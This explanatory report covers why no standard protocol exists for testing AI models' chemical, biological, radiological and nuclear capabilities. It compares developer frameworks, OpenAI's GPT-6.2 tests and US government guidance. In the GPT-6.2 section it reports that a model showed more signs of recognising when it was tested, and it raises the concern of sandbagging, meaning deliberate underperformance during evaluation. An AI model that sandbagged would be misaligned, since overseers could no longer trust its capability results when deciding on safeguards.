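# The absence of standard protocols for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability evaluation of AI models

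## What is a CBRN capability evaluation, and what would a standard protocol fix?

A CBRN capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon, run these tests before they release a model. Governments also run them, as do third-party assessors, which are organisations other than the developer that test a model or review the developer's tests. As of December 2026 these testers have no common procedure, so two of them can test the same model with equal care and get results that are very hard to compare.

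A model could help an attacker by supplying specialist knowledge, drafting a plan, working out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing, or contributing to the design of a molecule or device. Chemistry students and vaccine researchers want the same kinds of help, which is one reason developers rely on safeguards rather than removing these capabilities. The safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking who the user is.

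Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide how strong those safeguards must be. Most large developers base the decision on a safety framework, a published policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or reconsider the release. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, one typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy CBRN weapons. The timing of the decision matters because a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall them.

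This kind of testing entered public policy in 2023. In July, seven US companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their systems before release for risks including biological and cyber ones. In October, an executive order from President Biden directed federal agencies to create "robust, reliable, repeatable and standardized evaluations of AI systems". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, launched a US AI Safety Institute under that order, and Britain opened its own institute in November. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the US institute survived and, after two name changes, is now NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, reviewed this history after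 the revocation and reports that neither government had released a standardised method for biosecurity evaluation.

### Three kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers score the same way for every model. CBRN benchmarks mostly cover science closely related to weapons work. For example, the designers of ProtocolQA, part of a biology benchmark named LAB-Bench, inserted errors into public laboratory protocols for the model to find. Benchmarks are quick and cheap to run, and testers can repeat them on each new model. But once the leading models all score near the top, the benchmark no longer separates them, which evaluators call saturation. It can also be unclear what a good score proves. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol and would not need to find the planted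 error.

In expert red teaming, specialists play the attacker. They question the model at length, follow up on its answers and judge whether its help would be really useful. This can reveal dangers that nobody thought to write a benchmark question about, but the results depend heavily on who the specialists are and how long they spend. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, accept that red teaming can prove that a dangerous capability exists, but argue that it gives no stable basis for deciding whether a model would systematically help non-experts as a group.

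An uplift study measures how much a model increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task, compared with other available tools such as web search. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they have in mind and give the model to some of them, usually chosen at random, while the rest use only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, either a written plan or a harmless stand-in for the dangerous work, and the researchers compare the two groups' results. These studies are slow and expensive. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, then needed dozens of experts to grade the plans. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers could run such a study for every model.

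The same set of questions can produce different numbers in a benchmark, which tests a model alone, and in an uplift study, which measures how much the model improves people's answers. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for either legitimate research or misuse. The best models, working alone, answered about 67% correctly. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry improved from about 32% to about 48% when they had a model's help.

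### Capability, safeguards and risk

Capability is what a model can do when nothing restricts it. Testers prefer to measure it on a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, because a refusal hides ability that a determined user might still access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that assesses models for developers, therefore asks for versions without safety filters or safety training (*SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*).

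Safeguards need their own tests. SecureBio's BioTIER consists of 542 biology prompts at different levels of hazard, and its score reflects how many hazardous prompts a model refuses and how many harmless ones it answers. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the share of harmless prompts one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026. That jump does not imply that the model had learned any biology. Testers have no agreed way to judge safeguards either, a related problem that GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* discusses.

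Risk also depends on factors outside the model. Carter Musheno, in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs missing. A model can add rungs of information, planning and troubleshooting, but not fissile material, a laboratory or hands-on skill. The same model may therefore leave a novice far from being able to do harm but bring a well-equipped organisation close to it. A high score on a capability evaluation is evidence about risk, but estimating the risk also requires specifying who the attacker is and what they already have.

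### The choices a protocol has to fix

A standard protocol is a shared written procedure that fixes what testers test, how they do it, what they compare the result with and how they reach a verdict, so that different testers get comparable results. Gupta and colleagues report that existing CBRN evaluations differ on most of these points. They wrote down their own choices before testing an unreleased model, so their study is a useful illustration of what a protocol would have to settle:

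- The threat model, a stated account of who the attacker is, what they want to do and with what resources. Gupta and colleagues assumed a lone attacker with $7,500 in three of the four domains and a smuggler with $75,000 in the nuclear one. Their participants could have some college science but no completed degree in the subject. A tester worried about trained scientists would need different participants and probably harder tasks.
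- The domain and the steps covered. An attacker has to get through a chain of steps, from acquiring materials to delivering the weapon, and the chain differs between domains. In the study's nuclear scenario the goal was to acquire and move nuclear material, so a reassuring result there says little about weapon design.
- The tasks. Testers can set questions, written plans or practical laboratory work with harmless materials. Gupta and colleagues used written plans, which nobody carried out, so their experts had to estimate whether each plan would work.
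- The model version and the elicitation. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. It is awkward to standardise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of ten governments and the like, recommends identical scoring for every model but allows prompts to vary, since a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak. A protocol might have to fix how hard testers try and leave the exact wording to them.
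- The baseline. The Frontier Model Forum describes comparisons with an older model that the developer already considers safe, with human experts, and with people who work without the model. A new model can look harmless beside one of these and worrying beside another.
- The scoring. In Gupta and colleagues' study each plan received four to six expert ratings, from people who did not know whether its author had used the model. An extra expert stepped in when two ratings lay too far apart.
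- The decision rule, which turns scores into a verdict. Gupta and colleagues required a statistically significant improvement that also covered at least 10% of the scoring scale. The improvement had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an existing plan. This is a demanding rule, since a model that helped with only one of those jobs would not count. They confirmed material uplift in the radiological domain alone.
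- The reporting: which of these choices, and which results, the testers publish, and what they hold back because it could help an attacker.

The choice of comparison group and the threshold for significance can change an evaluation's conclusion, as an invented example shows. Suppose two testers want to know whether a model gives beginners significant help in repairing old mechanical clocks. Both find that 60 out of 100 beginners who use the model get the clock running. The first tester compares them with beginners who have only a printed manual, of whom 40 in 100 succeed. The gain is 20 percentage points, above the 15 this tester set in advance as significant, so the tester concludes that the model gives significant help. The second tester lets the comparison group search the web, and 50 in 100 succeed. The gain is then 10 points, below this tester's threshold of 25, so the second tester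 concludes that the model does not give significant help.

Neither tester has made a mistake, and both found the same performance among people using the model. Either difference in their methods would have been enough to produce opposite verdicts. If the first tester had allowed web search, the gain would have fallen to 10 points, below the required 15. If the first tester had kept the manual but required a gain of 25 points, the measured gain of 20 would have been too small. A regulator who received only the two verdicts could not tell that the disagreement came from the testers' methods rather than from the model.

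### Four things that could be standardised

People who call for a standard in this field may mean a standard for reporting, for how testing is conducted, for the test itself, or for the threshold. Some of these have progressed further than others.

Of the things a standard protocol would fix, reporting is the most developed. Developers usually publish their results in a model report, often called a system card, when they release a model. In 2025 Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a list of what such a report should disclose, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) then applied the list to the reports for three leading models. The standard started with chemical and biological benchmarks, so it leaves out radiological and nuclear testing.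 It also covers only disclosure, so two developers could follow it fully and still run entirely different tests.

The conduct of testing means good practice in running an evaluation on any subject. Guidance on this exists, but much of it is in draft or covers only part of the work. When NIST introduced its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers only automated tests. It leaves out red teaming, expert assessment and uplift studies, which together supply much of the evidence on CBRN. On 24 November 2026, NIST published a draft on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.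 Third-party assessors have also written a standard for themselves, AEF-1, which covers matters such as access to models and disclosure.

No public set of tasks covers all four domains and is accepted by both developers and governments. Several developers use the same public benchmarks, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that they may run and score them differently. DualChem is a public benchmark that came out of a research agreement between the company Scale AI and a government body, CAISSI, but it covers only chemistry.

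Developers are furthest from agreeing on the threshold. Each sets its own, and the level that matters changes as models improve. Anthropic, for example, already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, the question for Anthropic is now whether a model can replace or meaningfully speed up expert researchers. Another developer could assess whether its model helps beginners and report the result in much the same words.

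All of this concerns what is public, and governments may have protocols that outsiders cannot see. Pannu and colleagues describe a US national security memorandum of October 2024 that directed the Department of Defense to advance classified evaluations of whether models could contribute to deliberate biological threats. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes that framework as a test of hacking ability. The absence of a standard protocol therefore means only that there is no public protocol that developers and governments both accept. A classified protocol might work well for the agency that owns it, but it would not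 help an outsider compare two published results.

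## What do AI developers' own frameworks specify?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have each published a safety framework that covers chemical or biological weapons. These frameworks give much more detail about thresholds and safeguards than about capability tests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, says the company cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Its recommendations for the industry therefore call for a strong argument that the risk is low, but leave open how the developer should support it. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often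 for its board to approve them beforehand. Such frequent change is a serious objection to any standard protocol, since a fixed test could soon go out of date. But without tests specified in advance, outsiders cannot tell from the policy what Anthropic will run on its next model.

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain existing kinds of weapon and use them. It crosses the novel-weapons threshold if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's notes describe the novel-weapons threshold more concretely than most frameworks do. The team might have millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs from leading universities, the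 experts might number in the hundreds, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

### The thresholds compared

The table sets Anthropic's policy beside six other documents: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Anthropic's entry describes version 3.4, which is still listed as the latest on a page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December. The other entries paraphrase texts from 2025, and companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

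| Company and date of text | Threshold | Attacker assumed | Domains | Tests named | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 (known weapons) | Significant help to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Chemical, biological | None | Filters, access controls and security at least as strong as the company's existing "ASL-3" protections |
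| Anthropic, July 2026 (novel weapons) | Replaces the scarce expertise needed to develop new weapons | A well-resourced team with trained scientists | Chemical, biological | None | Protections of at least that strength for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (High) | Meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create known threats | Novices with basic relevant training | Chemical, biological | Automated tests and deeper studies, with no fixed set | Safeguards before release |
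| OpenAI, April 2025 (Critical) | Enables the development of a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Experts, or no human at all | Chemical, biological | As for High | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Uplift in reference scenarios that adds expected harm on a severe scale | People with low to medium resources | All four | Early-warning tests, with no fixed set | A reviewed safety argument before general release, and tighter security for the weights |
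| Meta, February 2025 | High: significant uplift towards a listed scenario. Critical: uniquely enables one | Depends on the scenario | Chemical, biological | No fixed set | High: no release until the risk falls. Critical: development stops |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | A scale of four levels, from low to critical | Someone seeking a CBRN weapon | All four | Benchmarks as early indicators, then a deeper assessment | Further safeguards at the two upper levels |
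| Amazon, February 2025 | Material uplift, beyond public tools, that lets the user reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Non-experts | All four | Benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies, with no fixed set | No release without adequate safeguards |
| xAI, August 2025 | Answers at least 1 in 20 restricted requests | Malicious users | All four | Refusal tests and some public benchmarks | Stronger safeguards before release |

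Most of these companies worry about a beginner making a known weapon, and several have a higher level for new weapons or for skilled attackers. Because these descriptions differ, Anthropic, Amazon and Google DeepMind could all test the same model honestly and announce different results. For example, a model might greatly help three trained microbiologists reproduce a known weapon but be almost useless to a beginner. It would not meet Anthropic's known-weapons threshold, which assumes an attacker with basic training, or its novel-weapons threshold, because the weapon is not new. It would not meet Amazon's threshold either. Google DeepMind might well count it, because the company sorts attackers by their resources and three scientists with little money would qualify.

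The frameworks also measure help against different baselines. OpenAI's 2025 text compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools, which improve every year. If each new model is only a little more helpful than the last, a comparison with current tools may never show a large increase, even though the total increase over several years is large. A fixed date avoids this problem but is harder to test against, because nobody can recruit a comparison group in 2026 that has never learned anything from a recent chatbot.

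The terms for the amount of help are even vaguer. The table includes "significant", "meaningful" and "material", all without numbers. OpenAI's 2025 framework does give figures for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But a tester who has measured a 12-point improvement in people's plans cannot tell from that definition whether 12 points is enough. It is possible to set a number, as Amazon's researchers did when they chose a minimum for their uplift experiment, but the company's framework does not require it.

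In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, and the scores cover only written commitments, which a company may exceed in practice. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. Higher scores do seem possible, since a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

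xAI's threshold has a number, but it measures something else. The company's criterion for release is how often a model answers restricted questions, which is a test of safeguards. A model could know far more about weapons than its predecessor and still pass, provided it refused. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes refusals as a way to avoid lowering the barriers to all four kinds of CBRN weapon. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that an input filter refuses almost all direct requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge. That is useful to know about the product, but it does not tell a reader how much the model could help someone who got past the filter, and it cannot be set beside another company's capability result.

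The companies also differ on whether to cover radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, describes a single threshold for a model that could "meaningfully assist" someone with any of the four kinds of weapon, but the thresholds in its current policy mention only chemical and biological ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework moved nuclear and radiological risks from the categories with formal thresholds to a group of subjects for further research, and Meta's 2025 framework does not include them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon kept all four kinds.

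There is a reasonable case for concentrating on biology, since a pandemic could kill far more people than a radiological device, and a nuclear weapon needs material that a model cannot supply. But Amazon's uplift experiment provides some evidence against the narrower list, because the researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. One experiment on an unreleased model is not enough to show that radiological weapons deserve priority, but it does show that a model could cross a threshold like Amazon's in a domain for which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had set none.

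### How OpenAI judged GPT-6.2

OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 shows how a company applies its framework to reach a decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups the biological tests under three headings: tests used to assess the High threshold, tests used to assess the Critical threshold, and "additional informational assessments". This grouping helpfully separates the tests that bear on the decision from those that OpenAI ran for information. The High and Critical headings mention only biology, although the decision covers biology and chemistry together.

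OpenAI concluded that both models meet the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, notes that results on the High-level tests had slipped slightly since the previous model, while the Critical-level tests showed a small net gain. OpenAI kept the High classification, which was reasonable because a slightly lower score on tests of beginner-level help does not prove that the models can no longer provide it. The open question was whether they had reached Critical. Mowshowitz doubted that they had, but was not confident.

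According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card, the company treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer, as High when it launched, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had met the threshold. A 2025 system card preserved by the document-tracking site ConductAtlas defines that threshold as being able to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule this ability out. This is a sensible policy for a company, but it means that two developers could both report High when one had measured uplift and the other had only been unable to rule it out.

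OpenAI also ran several newer tests on GPT-6.2. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, collects OpenAI's descriptions of them.

Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses a biology experiment will support. OpenAI obtained 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, who had done the work in 2025 or 2026. The model reads an experiment's background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result will support the hypothesis. Unpublished results are a good choice because the model cannot have seen them in its training data. But with only 21 results, each one accounts for almost 5% of the score if the test weights them equally, so a modest difference between two models could easily be due to chance.

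In EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent and implement new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as estimating a protein's stability. The benchmark measures each method's accuracy on data the model has not seen and grades its novelty separately. OpenAI reasons that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to foresee. The test is therefore an indirect measure of weapons capability, and a model could score very well for benign reasons.

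Sequitur Research, an outside organisation, built the third test, a simulated laboratory. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a way to check the results, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It planned the experiment, operated simulated instruments, handled samples, recovered from mistakes and interpreted data without further guidance once a run had begun. The simulation assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility. The test relates more closely to OpenAI's Critical threshold than a quiz would, because part of that threshold concerns a model completing the whole process without people. But OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet have an indicative threshold for concerning uplift in this test.

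Because the simulated laboratory test had no threshold, its result could inform the people making the decision but could not trigger anything by itself. OpenAI calls Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench "exploratory" too, which suggests that they had a similar role. Only the tests under the High and Critical headings counted formally. A strong result on any of the three exploratory tests is therefore not a sign that GPT-6.2 was near Critical, nor is a weak one a sign that it was safe.

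OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of the model without safeguards, in a secure setting, about ideas for new biological threats. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge looking for dangerous ideas. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical concerns helping an expert to develop a new threat, and an expert would ask much better questions than these. Two people's judgement is also weak evidence, especially when others cannot check it, although OpenAI has a good reason to keep the findings private, since they could point attackers towards harmful ideas.

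SecureBio tested the model separately. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. It tested several versions of the same underlying model, some with safeguards disabled. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work, an early version without the usual filters scored about 61%, roughly three points above the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. The baseline for human experts is 21.6%. Scores fell on a molecular biology benchmark and on one covering highly specialised biology. SecureBio found no "distinct step change" in biological capability, which fits OpenAI's own mixed results.

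SecureBio's more important finding was that, with the outer filters off, the early version refused only 2.1% of requests in one high-risk test, where earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would still have been blocked, but the model's own refusals matter if someone gets past the filters. The outside test therefore led to a change in the released model's safeguards but not in the capability verdict.

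OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz was concerned about "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its true ability during an evaluation. There is no evidence that this happened in the biology tests, but the possibility weakens any argument that rests on a low capability score, including the argument that a model has not reached Critical.

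### From helping beginners to replacing experts

Anthropic and OpenAI already treat their leading models as past the lower threshold. Anthropic's tests for new models therefore concentrate on the novel-weapons threshold, called CB-2 in its model reports. For OpenAI, the remaining question is whether a model reaches the Critical threshold.

This changes what the older tests can do. Developers designed many of them to rule out a danger if a model scored low. They reasoned that anyone making a biological weapon must be able to solve certain laboratory problems, so a model that cannot help with even a harmless version of those problems probably cannot help much with the weapon. A high score was weaker evidence of danger, because a real attack has many other steps, but the developer could no longer rule the danger out and would strengthen its safeguards.

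Once a model scores well on all of these tests, they cannot distinguish higher levels of capability. Any competent biologist can find errors in a published protocol, so a model as good as a decent graduate student would be as likely to get a perfect score as one that could replace a world-leading specialist. Developers need harder tests, and they also need to establish what a low score on those tests would rule out.

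The tests OpenAI ran on another model in October show this change. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at the life sciences, lists eight tests under biological and chemical risk, all of them about biology. Four are the familiar kind, covering laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and knowledge. The other four are closer to research problems, such as predicting how a protein will function.

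Tests for the upper level are much harder to build. A test for beginners can recruit hundreds of ordinary participants and mark their work against known answers. But if only a few hundred people in the world have the relevant expertise, as Anthropic suggests, developers cannot recruit a large group, and those people are busy. A truly new weapon also has no known answers to mark against, and nobody would want to write them. Developers therefore use substitutes: a small set of unpublished experiments, inventions in a neighbouring field, a simulated laboratory, or the opinion of two experts. Each seems reasonable, but each measures only one part of a specialist's work, and it is not clear how to combine the results into an overall judgement.

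Anthropic has also changed the definition of the upper level as its models approached it. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. By spring 2026 the threshold concerned teams with moderate resources and some expert support. In May 2026 the company adopted the present wording, which concerns replacing world-leading specialists. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic describes the May change as a clarification. In the policy's own change log, however, the company writes that the change "revises" the threshold to follow the real concern more closely.

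The change probably matters to testers. A model that made an expert-backed team twice as fast, without replacing any of its leading members, could have met the earlier description but might not meet the new one. The new wording is more specific, which makes the threshold easier to test. But anyone comparing Anthropic's verdicts on two models, one from before May and one from after, has to check which definition each verdict used.

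Crossing the novel-weapons threshold also commits Anthropic to less than the threshold's description suggests. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February rewrite, explains that Anthropic promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections at both the chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. For novel weapons, Anthropic also says it will extend those protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share its advice with policymakers. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which developers would need a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to succeed. Meeting that standard would probably require much tighter security for model weights. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone, because a company that paused while others continued could leave the least careful developers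 to set the pace. A regulator who learns that a model has crossed the threshold should therefore not assume that the stricter measures are in place.

The older tests can still show whether a small or cheap model has caught up with last year's leading one, which matters most when a company plans to publish the weights. They can also reveal that a new version has unexpectedly lost or gained ability. Companies do not all reach the thresholds at the same time, so a test that is useless for Anthropic's best model may still be decisive for a smaller developer's. A standard protocol would need both easier and harder tests, and a rule for when a developer may stop running the easier ones.

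### What the developers have agreed together

Developers can settle some of these questions through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its report on capability assessments and its taxonomy of pre-release safety tests are the closest the large companies have come to a common position. SecureBio refers to the taxonomy when it explains its own pre-release testing, so the vocabulary has spread beyond the Forum's members.

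The Forum's members agree on the general approach. An evaluation should start from a threat, test for the abilities it requires, make a proper attempt to draw out what the model can do, and compare the results with a meaningful reference point. The Forum accepts benchmarks, expert red teaming and uplift studies as evidence. Its example of a typical threshold is almost identical to Anthropic's known-weapons threshold and close to OpenAI's High threshold.

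The Forum lets each member decide nearly everything that would make two results comparable. It describes several possible baselines but requires none of them, and each company chooses the tasks, the scoring and how large an increase counts as worrying. The Forum's typical threshold is the lower one, which the leading models have already reached. Its guidance is not binding. A voluntary body may be unable to go further, because its members compete with one another and would have to agree on a number that could delay their own products.

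Every developer accepts that it should try hard to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation, but this general agreement leaves open how much work is required. In its online change history, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its early evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it considered the risk of a badly understated result low. Its policy at the time was nevertheless more precise than it is today, and mentioned a figure of 1% of computing power for elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that kind of detail with a general requirement to match the effort of a likely attacker, because specific methods went out of date. Two companies could both claim to meet that requirement after doing very different amounts of work.

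Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties, rather than developers, decide which companies must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are good enough. It also recommends that countries try to harmonise the standards of evidence they ask for. It suggests that standards bodies and auditors could review the arguments under voluntary schemes until governments do this.

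## What have governments specified and tested?

Governments could supply the common procedure that developers have not agreed on, and some now have skilled testers and access to unreleased models. The US government alone had completed more than 40 evaluations of advanced models by May 2026. Governments have also published guidance on how to choose a benchmark, run it and analyse the scores, but none of it provides a set of CBRN tasks or a score that should count as dangerous.

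### American guidance on evaluation

In October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute asked the public for help with testing AI models built for chemistry and biology, such as those that help with drug discovery, rather than general-purpose chatbots. FedScoop's *NIST narrows in on risks related to chem-bio AI models* reports that the institute sought ideas for benchmarks, evaluation tools and ways to reduce the security risks. Replies were due by 3 December, seven weeks before a new administration took office. The request set no rules, but it could have been a first step towards a public chemical and biological test.

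The institute was also drafting NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which advised developers on preventing the misuse of general-purpose models. The second draft, from January 2025, had an appendix on chemical and biological misuse that covered how a company should identify, measure and manage the risk, but did not include a set of test questions. In March 2026 NIST (2026) presented its AI work to an advisory committee and listed three evaluation documents, AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4, but not AI 800-1. The omission suggests that the work had moved towards general measurement, though it does not prove that NIST has abandoned the draft.

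In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since become CAISSI, but it produced most of its guidance under the earlier name.

CAISI released the draft of AI 800-2, on benchmark practice, in January 2026. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. NIST took comments until 31 March, and the document was still an initial draft in July, when other governments' guidance cited it. Its advice applies equally to a test of chemistry and a test of arithmetic. Two testers who followed it would describe their work in similar ways, which would make differences between their tests easier to find, but they could still use entirely different questions.

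In February 2026, NIST published AI 800-3, which is about statistics. NIST's *New Report* explains that a single accuracy figure can describe both how well a model does on the exact questions in a benchmark, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, and how well it would do on all the similar questions the benchmark represents, which NIST calls generalised accuracy. Generalised accuracy is less certain, because a different selection of questions might have produced a different score.

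Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions about laboratory work correctly. The standard error of its generalised accuracy is the square root of (0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. Another model that scored 66% might be no better at the subject as a whole. With only 21 questions, the number of experimental results in OpenAI's Bio-Probe, the interval would extend about 21 points in each direction. This uncertainty matters a great deal for CBRN tests, which are often small because few experts can write good questions.

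NIST also demonstrates a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, if *p* is the probability of a correct answer, then log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) equals the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. This method can reduce uncertainty and help testers find faulty questions, but it relies on more assumptions than a simple average. NIST tried it on 22 AI models and three general benchmarks. One benchmark includes chemistry and biology questions, but none of them tests weapons knowledge.

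The newest of these general documents, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), moves further from a fixed test. It introduces a four-stage method with which an organisation designs its own assessment ("TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). NIST published the draft in August and took comments until 6 October. It wants the method to be customisable because AI has so many uses. This is sensible for a hospital and a bank that want to test very different products, but it would not solve the main problem in CBRN evaluation, where the aim is comparable results.

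The November 2026 draft on uplift comes closer to the subject, but it too is a draft on good practice.

### What CAISI tests

CAISI's own testing is more specific than its guidance. The March 2026 presentation from NIST describes national security evaluations in the cyber, chemical and biological domains, but does not list radiological or nuclear risks. CAISI also chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), through which it can draw on expertise from other parts of government. Its members include the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War.

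CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reports that CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers often provide versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Some of the models CAISI has evaluated remain unreleased.

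These are very good conditions for measuring capability. The agreements that NIST described in March also let CAISI ignore a developer's usual terms of service to try to break the model's safeguards. Separate agreements with outside organisations, including SecureBio and the research institute RAND, give it access to private benchmarks. CAISI tests models from five companies, so it could compare them on the same questions without waiting for the companies to agree on a standard.

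CAISI may already do this, but outsiders cannot tell. The agreements provide for confidential sharing of results. Outsiders know that there have been more than 40 evaluations, but not how many covered chemistry or biology, what tasks the testers used, or how the models did. When a developer reports that CAISI tested its model, the public therefore learns very little about what the tests found.

### A classified benchmark for hacking

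The US government has come closest to a formal procedure in cybersecurity. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The agencies also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

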